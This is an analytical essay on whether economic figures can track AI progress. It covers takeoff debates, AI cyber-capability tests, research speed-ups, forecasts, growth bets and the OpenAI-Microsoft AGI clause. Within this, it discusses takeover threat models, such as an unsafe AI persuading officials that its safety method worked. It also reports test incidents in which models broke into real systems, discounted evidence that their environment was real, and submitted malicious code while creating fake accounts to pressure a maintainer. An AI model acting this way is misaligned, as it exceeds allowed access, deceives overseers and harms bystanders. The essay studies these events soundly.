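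Suppose a task takes a person four hours. Giving it to an agent takes ten minutes, checking the result takes thirty, and if the agent has failed, the person does the whole task from scratch. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, the average time falls to about two hours 50 minutes, a saving of 29%. At 79% the saving is 62%, and at 25% it is 8%. But if checking takes two hours, the 46% agent makes the person about 20 minutes slower on average. A benchmark that reports only the success rate leaves out checking time, which may matter as much to an employer as the next gain in the score.

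Tests of people working with AI can measure that time directly, along with cases where a failed attempt still saves some effort. They cost more than automatic tests, and their results depend on the users' skill and go out of date quickly as users learn new habits. Ho adds that AI could succeed at today's tasks without eliminating his job, because other parts of the job would become the hard ones. If Claude wrote better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff, the staff would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

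## Whether serious dangers could arrive before economic change

An AI agent that fails at ordinary office work may still be good at breaking into computer networks or persuading officials, so some dangers could arrive while the economy looks normal. Daniel Kokotajlo made this case in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He thinks that forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk, and that this point could easily come years before economic growth speeds up.

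### Two effects with different delays

Kokotajlo doubts that anything other than AI will greatly accelerate world growth within about twenty years, so he treats faster growth as an effect of AI capabilities. A point of no return caused by AI would also be an effect of AI capabilities. But the two effects may require different capabilities, and one may take longer than the other to appear once AI has the capabilities it requires.

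Suppose AI becomes able to do most jobs in 2030, and firms need ten years to reorganise before growth jumps. In 2034 AI also becomes able to outmanoeuvre the people who would restrain it, and needs only a year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2035, before growth jumps in 2040, even though the economically useful capability came first. Different delays could reverse the order. Kokotajlo accepts this, and says anyone who expects the two dates to be close must show that both the capabilities and the delays are similar.

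The limited claim that growth is an unreliable proxy is hard to dispute. Kokotajlo also believes that the point of no return will probably come before economic change, and the case for that depends on how plausible his scenarios are.

In some scenarios, serious dangers arrive before economic change because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to transform the economy, but a political faction might gladly pay $1 million a day for a single brilliant adviser. In other scenarios, the dangers arrive first because faster growth requires new products, factories and chip plants, while a war or a political struggle can be over much sooner, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

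An unsafe AI system might be able to win without conquering anything, by neutralising its opponents, whom Kokotajlo described in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. If its developer's safety method had failed, the system would only have to persuade officials that the method had worked, and plenty of respected people would already be saying so. A company that dismissed the risks could also win the argument about them by using an AI with no aims of its own.

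In other scenarios, rival superpowers keep their best AI research off the market, or persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that people cannot agree on how to govern AI. Someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe, which could be easier than accelerating the world economy. Research tools might also improve so fast that a far more dangerous generation arrives before the previous one has affected economic growth.

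Kokotajlo argues that having so many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen. But he gives no probabilities for them, and an opponent could also list many ways for growth to come first. The number of scenarios is therefore weak evidence that serious dangers will probably arrive before growth does.

### The colonial precedent

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. World output was still growing roughly as it had since antiquity, and did not really speed up until around 1850. Many societies outside Europe had passed something like a point of no return at least 150 years before that.

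He warns against relying heavily on this analogy and takes seriously an objection to it from Christiano. Disease also killed a large share of the people of the Americas, so it is hard to tell how much of the conquest was due to a technological lead. World output was also an especially crude measure, since anyone tracking silver shipments across the Atlantic would have seen a great economic change in the sixteenth century. The precedent is therefore better evidence against relying on total growth than against using economic data in general.

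### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who pioneered the training of models from human feedback, expects economic growth to accelerate before serious dangers arrive. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year over those four years, roughly six times the usual rate.

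The best argument for his view is that weaker systems would be profitable first. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it at length. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would transform the economy almost as quickly. Developers try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve fairly smoothly. He also told Kokotajlo that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could start using each generation before a substantially better one arrived.

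History mostly fits this pattern. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. But these exceptions fall in the millennia when farming was spreading, and Karnofsky defines transformative AI by comparing it with that kind of transition.

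Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, replied that an early version of a technology can exist without having much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced no useful power. Regulation can also limit the effect of a better tool. If researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but approval takes months, designing one in an hour barely speeds up its release. Yudkowsky therefore expected economic growth to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly.

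*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that gradual progress in AI could also produce a sudden jump in growth, because AI starts as a small part of the economy. Suppose AI produces 0.25% of output and this part quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. The whole economy would grow by about 3% in the first year, 5% in the second, 13% in the third and 41% in the fourth.

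| Year | AI output | Other output | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 99.75 | 100 | |
| 1 | 1 | 101.7 | 102.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 103.8 | 107.8 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 16 | 105.9 | 121.9 | 13% |
| 4 | 64 | 108.0 | 172.0 | 41% |
| 5 | 256 | 110.1 | 366.1 | 113% |

Total output rises by 72% over four years and then more than doubles in the fifth. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI's output grows at the same rate throughout. If AI's output only tripled each year, the takeoff would count as slow. The economy grows by 4.9% in year 2, which could be mistaken for an ordinary boom, three years before it more than doubles in a single year.

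Evidence from 2026 supports Christiano's premise more than his conclusion. Weaker systems have been profitable to sell, as Anthropic's fivefold rise in revenue shows, but world output is so large that tens of billions of dollars hardly affect its growth. In November, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. A takeover that soon would almost certainly come before world output had completed a four-year doubling.

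### Attacks on computer networks

Cybersecurity is the best test so far of whether a dangerous capability can arrive before economic change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models attack simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the task, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours.

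AISI then built harder tests. The hardest took five months to make and had stronger security and no deliberately included way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 and that AISI's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer.

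AISI had already underestimated twice how fast AI cyber capabilities were growing. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the new trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

For the December result, AISI turned off the models' safeguards, no defenders responded to the attacks, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with the public versions against a company watching its network.

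So far, recorded harm has grown more slowly than capability. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted over 100,000 newly published software flaws in 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives about 48,000 for all of 2025. VulnCheck credits AI with most of what it is seeing. But *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, also from VulnCheck, found only 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. For flaws that people had found with AI, the figure was 1.3% (14 of 1,061).

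The falling percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because AI has greatly increased the number of published flaws. VulnCheck's figures imply that about 35,000 were published in the first half of 2026. If half of the 2025 total appeared in the first half of that year, the number published rose by almost 50%, while the number newly exploited by attackers rose by roughly 8%. A second firm, Rapid7, counted only serious flaws. It found that 8,539 were published in one quarter of 2026, double the number a year earlier, while the number newly exploited held steady at about 40.

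A count of newly exploited flaws also misses attackers who use old weaknesses more often. On 24 November, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) was less reassuring, finding that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

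Within eight months, models went from sometimes beating a weak practice network to reliably beating a hardened one, and real attacks increased by the end of the year. National productivity figures barely moved in the same period. This supports Kokotajlo's point that harm and growth can follow capability at different speeds. The harm so far is still a long way from a point of no return, and the NCSC says that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen.

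### Research that nobody sells

Economic data are least informative when a company uses AI only for its own research, because there is no customer and so no revenue. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, but none of that use was a sale. Statisticians count a company's own research as investment, but they generally value it by what it costs. If a laboratory spends $1 billion on research and AI helps it make two years' progress in one, they still record $1 billion. Figures on data-centre spending include the laboratory's chips, but do not show whether those chips are used to serve customers or to train the next model.

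The companies disagree about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In October, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Google DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to computing power and organisational investment. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

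Anthropic's and METR's numbers can be reconciled. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and people spent the time they saved on the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). That is near the bottom of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times. The gain would be smaller if supervising Claude took much time, or if experiments had to wait for computing power. The comparison is also limited because Anthropic based the 26% on ratings by its own models, and METR's estimate does not separate the effect of AI from that of extra staff or chips.

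Google DeepMind's position is less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Either much had changed since the October report, or he was using the term loosely to mean any help AI gives its developers.

Better measurements are possible. Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, recommended that laboratories track the pace of their software progress, test whether AI can complete hard research tasks alone, and use surveys and randomised trials to measure how much it helps their staff. These measurements require access to the laboratory, but they can be made before a product sells.

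Companies may also withhold a model because they consider it dangerous. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

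Employees' accounts are weaker evidence than published tests, and Axios's sources disagreed about whether the problem was fixable. But if the sources are right about the gap, caution over releases will delay economic effects without necessarily delaying research, since a company could still use an unreleased model to help build its successor. This would resemble Kokotajlo's scenario of superpowers hoarding technology, but with safety as the motive instead of military rivalry. Public benchmarks would not cover the unreleased models either.

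### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI Snake Oil that people who fear a point of no return confuse capability with power. Capability is a system's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, while power is its ability to change the surrounding world, which depends on what people connect it to. Their example is a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which moves from abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, to actions, such as using the internet and ordering materials. A model on a sealed computer could have all of those abilities but be unable to take any of those actions. They expect businesses to have strong reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

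This exposes a gap in Kokotajlo's argument. Many of his scenarios require people to give AI a budget, an audience or a role in government, and they might refuse. AISI's December test has the same gap, since its staff chose to give the models access to the network. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone could keep a decisive lead secret, because hundreds of thousands of specialists work on AI and knowledge spreads quickly.

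In 2026, however, several systems gained power that nobody had meant to give them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests that summer, models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic got into real systems, mostly using basic methods. Anthropic disclosed four such cases. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their environment was real.

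AISI had an incident of its own while comparing two practice networks, an exercise in which it ran seven models 122 times. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. AISI says no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. The testers had given the model some power by leaving internet access on, but they had not intended it to be used this way.

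These incidents partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, because a properly sealed test would have prevented them. Developers can also reduce the power their models have. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, and it now trains them without a live connection. But a safeguard that can fail because of one configuration mistake is weaker than the phrase "people decide" suggests. Relying on it also becomes riskier as models get better at finding such mistakes.

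Competition is a bigger problem for their reply, because many separate parties make the decision. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. By June it had released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Other developers catch up too. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models in cyber capability by less than they had in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months. Its comparison did not cover the jump that began with Claude Mythos Preview, so the gap may have widened again. Still, knowledge spreads quickly, which makes restraint difficult as well as hoarding. A company that withholds a model may only delay the danger until somebody else builds a similar one.

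Criminals do not share the business incentives that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on. The NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks partly to cheap, capable open models. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If a hospital's security agent shuts down the wrong server, it causes the kind of outage the hospital was trying to prevent, whereas an attacker loses very little from the same mistake. Defenders therefore have good reason to supervise their agents closely, but doing so puts them at a greater disadvantage as attacks become faster.

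## How the choice of measure changes forecasts

In 2026, one group of forecasters expected AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, another expected AGI around 2050, and a panel of economists expected economic growth to stay close to normal. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about the future, but much of it exists because the groups were predicting different events.

### Researchers, occupations and growth

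The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo helps to run. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will "likely arrive at some point in 2027". By its definition, a company would choose this AI, working without human researchers, over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a broader event. The institute asked its panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires an AI system on the market that can outperform a "90th percentile professional human employee" in "every primarily non-physical occupation". In each occupation, the system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five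 times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Forecast | Event | Answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers alone beat the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
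| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100 |

A laboratory could pass the first test with an expensive, unreleased model that was very bad at tax law, whereas the institute's definition requires a product that works in every desk job. Someone could therefore accept a forecast of 2027 for the first and a much later date for the second.

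Definitions explain only part of the gap. AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would easily meet the institute's standard of performance. It would then need only a commercial release, a low enough price and the panel's agreement, which might take a few years but hardly twenty. The two groups also disagree about how fast capabilities will improve. The panel answered before the autumn's results, and progress was already faster than some of its forecasts implied. Its median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

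The median date of 2050 also applies only if the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The chance of such agreement by 2050 is therefore about 40% (half of 80%). It would become more likely than not in the late 2050s, judging by the panel's 75% mark of 2065.

Even the same people can give very different dates depending on the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Their answers also depended heavily on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

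Growth forecasts concern yet another event. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Every group's median forecast for American economic growth from 2025 to 2029 was about 2.5% a year, slightly above official projections. The economists forecast this even though they gave, on average, a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. "Moderate" progress already meant AI that could do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days.

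Survey respondents then forecast growth under rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected growth of 3.3% a year for 2025–2029 and 3.5% for 2045–2049, while AI professionals expected 3.7% and 5.3%. Even assuming nearly all the capability that AI enthusiasts predict, the median economist forecast growth rates that America has seen before.

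### One capability, two dates

Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to be able to do most bookkeeping by 2028. Both are asked when AI will "take over bookkeeping". The first says 2028. The second says 2033 to 2048, allowing 5 to 20 years for firms to reorganise and for regulators and customers to adjust. They would make the same bet on any bookkeeping test held in 2028, even though their answers differ by up to two decades. Asking each of them when AI will be able to do the work and when it will take over would show that they disagree only about the lag.

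Karger and colleagues asked experts to forecast growth assuming a fixed level of AI capability. They found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. If forecasters agreed on when AI would reach a given capability, most of their disagreement about growth would therefore remain.

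The lag also makes an economic date much harder to narrow down. Suppose the capability date is uncertain by about two years in either direction and the lag by about five. If the two errors are independent, the economic date is uncertain by √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4 years. Learning the exact capability date would reduce this only to 5 years. A year of excellent benchmark data might therefore barely affect the economic forecast, even if it greatly changed the capability forecast.

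Capability dates can be very uncertain as well. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain a simple way to forecast an "Automated Coder", AI so good that the leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make it 20 times as fast. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19:

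months needed = 5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21

This gives May 2028. If AI made coding only 1.04 times as fast, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considered plausible, the same calculation would give 44 months, or spring 2030. The result also assumes that the trend continues, so Naam's criticism of extrapolated trends applies here too.

The August forecasts combined this method with two others, one based on time horizons and one on AI revenue, and all three gave similar dates. So forecasters who care mainly about capability can still use an economic measure. Kokotajlo's overall median for the arrival of an Automated Coder was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before October 2070.

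### What a flat productivity figure can show

How far a new figure should change a forecast depends on how likely that figure was under each view of the future. Say a forecaster thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Productivity growth stays flat for a year. She thinks this had a probability of 0.8 if progress is fast, because of the lag, and 0.95 if it is slow. By Bayes' rule,

probability of fast progress = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

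She should lower her estimate from 50% to about 46%. The flat figure is very weak evidence for slow progress, because it was expected under both views.

A boom would have changed her estimate far more, raising it to 80%, because it had a probability of 0.2 under fast progress and 0.05 under slow progress. Flat figures become more informative over time, since fast progress should eventually reach the economy. In the table, the probability of a flat figure under slow progress stays at 0.95.

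| Probability of a flat figure if progress is fast | Estimate for fast progress after a flat figure | Estimate after a boom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (effects have had little time to appear) | 46% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 91% |
| 0.2 (effects should have appeared by now) | 17% | 94% |

Someone who expects a two-year lag will soon be using the bottom row, while someone who expects a twenty-year lag will stay in the top row until the 2040s, so they can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same report. Several flat years are stronger evidence than one. If each year were independent, five of them would lower the estimate from 50% to 30%, but the actual drop should be smaller because whatever slowed adoption in 2027 will probably still be there in 2028.

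Forecasters should write down in advance how long they expect AI progress to take to show up in economic figures. Otherwise anyone who believes in fast progress can extend the lag every time the figures are lower than predicted.

The November update from the AI Futures Project contains a more informative observation. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. If the chance had been 40% under a rival model, this observation would lead someone who had considered the two models equally likely to put 91% on the rival.

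However, the calculation assumes that the 1.7 is correct. The low end of METR's range for the total acceleration, 1.3 times, would have been much less surprising under the August model. The estimate is available earlier than productivity statistics, which are weak evidence mainly because they arrive late, but it is imprecise.

### Growth scenarios and bets

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy in 2030. They say the scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them.

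| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues therefore say that the muted effects so far are consistent with both the modest scenario and the very beginning of a more extreme one. By 2030, a single year's growth figure could rule out the extreme scenario, but it could not distinguish the modest scenario from no AI at all, because a difference of 0.4 points is well within ordinary year-to-year variation.

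The extreme scenario is not an upper limit, because the model leaves out advanced robots and some of the ways in which AI research could speed itself up. It also leaves out catastrophes, which could lower the figures. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

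Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put each person's answers into the model, the median result was growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030. In Karger and colleagues' survey, where people forecast growth directly, the public's median was 2.4% a year for 2025–2029. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the periods and respondents differ. But people may well hold beliefs about AI that imply much faster growth than they would forecast, or the model may overestimate the growth that those beliefs imply.

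Moll and Imas list several forecasts of double-digit growth from people in the AI industry, some well above the extreme scenario. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the decade ahead. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for the economy doubling in the 2030s.

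Moll has bet against growth of this kind, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real American GDP per person is at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. Otherwise Moll and his partner, Andrew Ho, win. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. Both sides can therefore think the bet is a good one if MacAskill's side puts the chance above 20% and Moll's side puts it below.

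The 20% is an imperfect estimate of anyone's belief. Money would be worth less to the winners in a country that had just become 15% richer, so they might want better odds than their true estimate justifies. MacAskill avoids part of this problem by giving any winnings to charity.

Measuring growth from the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 104 within a year, it would have grown by almost 16% but would be only 4% above its peak, so the bet would not pay out. Under the terms, only human beings count as population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

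The bet's threshold is very high. If GDP per person grew by 10% a year for the seven years to the end of 2033, it would nearly double and AI would pass Nadella's test, but Moll would still win. Anthropic's extreme scenario would probably be just enough for Moll to lose, because the paper's 15.4% is a logarithmic rate, equal to about 16.6% in ordinary terms before subtracting population growth. The bet is a good test of explosive growth, but AI could transform the economy without reaching the threshold.

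An older bet, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, runs until 2043. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett is proved right if either world output or world energy consumption in any year exceeds 130% of its previous peak. The energy clause is sensible because economists would disagree most about how to measure output when the economy was changing fast.

### Which questions can be settled

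People can learn from a forecast only if they can later agree on whether it was right, and that is much easier with some measures than with others.

| Measure | What settles the question | Could the answer change later? | How soon forecasters get feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A published score under stated rules | Yes, if testers correct or add results | Weeks to months |
| Scientific milestone | A checked solution to a named problem | Rarely | At irregular intervals |
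| AI companies' revenue | Company statements and press reports | Yes, as better figures emerge | Months |
| AI able to replace a type of worker | Somebody's judgement | Yes, if opinions change | Perhaps only once |
| GDP growth | An official figure | Yes, for years | Every quarter, but after the lag |

Forecasts of benchmark scores are harder to check than they seem. Epoch AI changed the result for one benchmark, OSWorld, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review of 2025 forecasts. The final score on another benchmark covered only five of its seven tasks. The same set of forecasts included a question about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion, which was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

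The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is even harder to verify, because no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to find out whether it prefers AI to them. The Forecasting Research Institute handled this difficulty by asking when most of its own panel would agree that AGI exists, which the panel can settle by voting. However, panelists who are slow to agree could delay that date even if the technology is the same.

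Official GDP figures are revised after they are first published. Moll and his opponents agreed that if an early estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will use the government's third estimate for that quarter, and that later revisions will not change the result. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff takes longer to settle than either bet, because it requires world output to double over a complete four-year period.

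Quick feedback lets forecasters correct themselves, and the AI Futures Project has done this often. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August, his median was November 2027. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but a plan that needs a fixed deadline should not be based on a date that moves two years in well under a year.

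### How past forecasts did

The best comparison of forecasts across types of measure comes from a survey of 421 people at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concludes that respondents were mostly right about benchmark scores and had mixed results on real-world effects. The last column of the table below gives a stricter measure, the actual change divided by the change the median forecaster expected, so 100% would be a perfect forecast.

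| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
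| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were very accurate. The other three got the direction right but missed the size of the change by a third or more. The forecasts for revenue and public concern were less accurate, and they erred in opposite directions. Some of the revenue error arose because the organisers' starting figure was out of date. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, this would have given at most $19.2 billion.

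These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. As a group, they still underestimated AI sales by almost half, which counts against the idea that enthusiasts always exaggerate economic effects. It doesn't show that they would also have underestimated productivity, which the survey didn't cover.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has a similar record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the scenario's quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later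 than predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to write the scenario they were grading. Their overall score also depends on how they average the predictions, since the same data gave 65% when they averaged categories and 75% when they averaged individual predictions.

Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores is little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Someone can forecast these scores well and still expect human-level AI to take a long time if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

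Forecasters have been too cautious about milestones in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, of the gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad that it achieved in July 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. This happened within a year. If the chance were the same each year, 60% over 15 years would imply about a 6% chance in the first. Both forecasts were too low, though two famous surprises are not a fair sample of all the milestones people have forecast.

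Growth forecasts have been tested the least, because few give a figure for a date that has already passed. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, gave one that proved too high. He argued that the American economy would be able to sustain growth of more than 3.5% a year from around 2002, but growth has averaged a little over 2% since then. Karger and colleagues' first forecasts can be checked in 2030. Acemoglu's 2024 forecast of AI's effect on TFP covers ten years, but nobody will be able to check it directly even in 2034, because no official statistic records how much of a country's productivity growth came from AI.

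## How the choice of measure changes policy and contracts

A forecaster can replace a poor measure of AI progress the next year. Replacing it is harder once a legislature has written it into law or a company has written it into a contract, as OpenAI and Microsoft learned over almost seven years.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it only "pre-AGI" technologies. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that the only public definition of AGI at first was the one in OpenAI's charter, which was based on economically valuable work, and that OpenAI's board decided whether a system met it. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft feared an early declaration of AGI based on one high-performing model, which could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights.

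This arrangement gave the decision to the side that stood to gain from it. The charter was a weak check on the board because its definition is hard to apply before a system is in real use, as The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out.

A 2023 agreement defined AGI by potential profit, according to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The threshold was in dollars, but it applied to what the systems could earn, so until OpenAI had actually earned that much, somebody would have to judge whether they could. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

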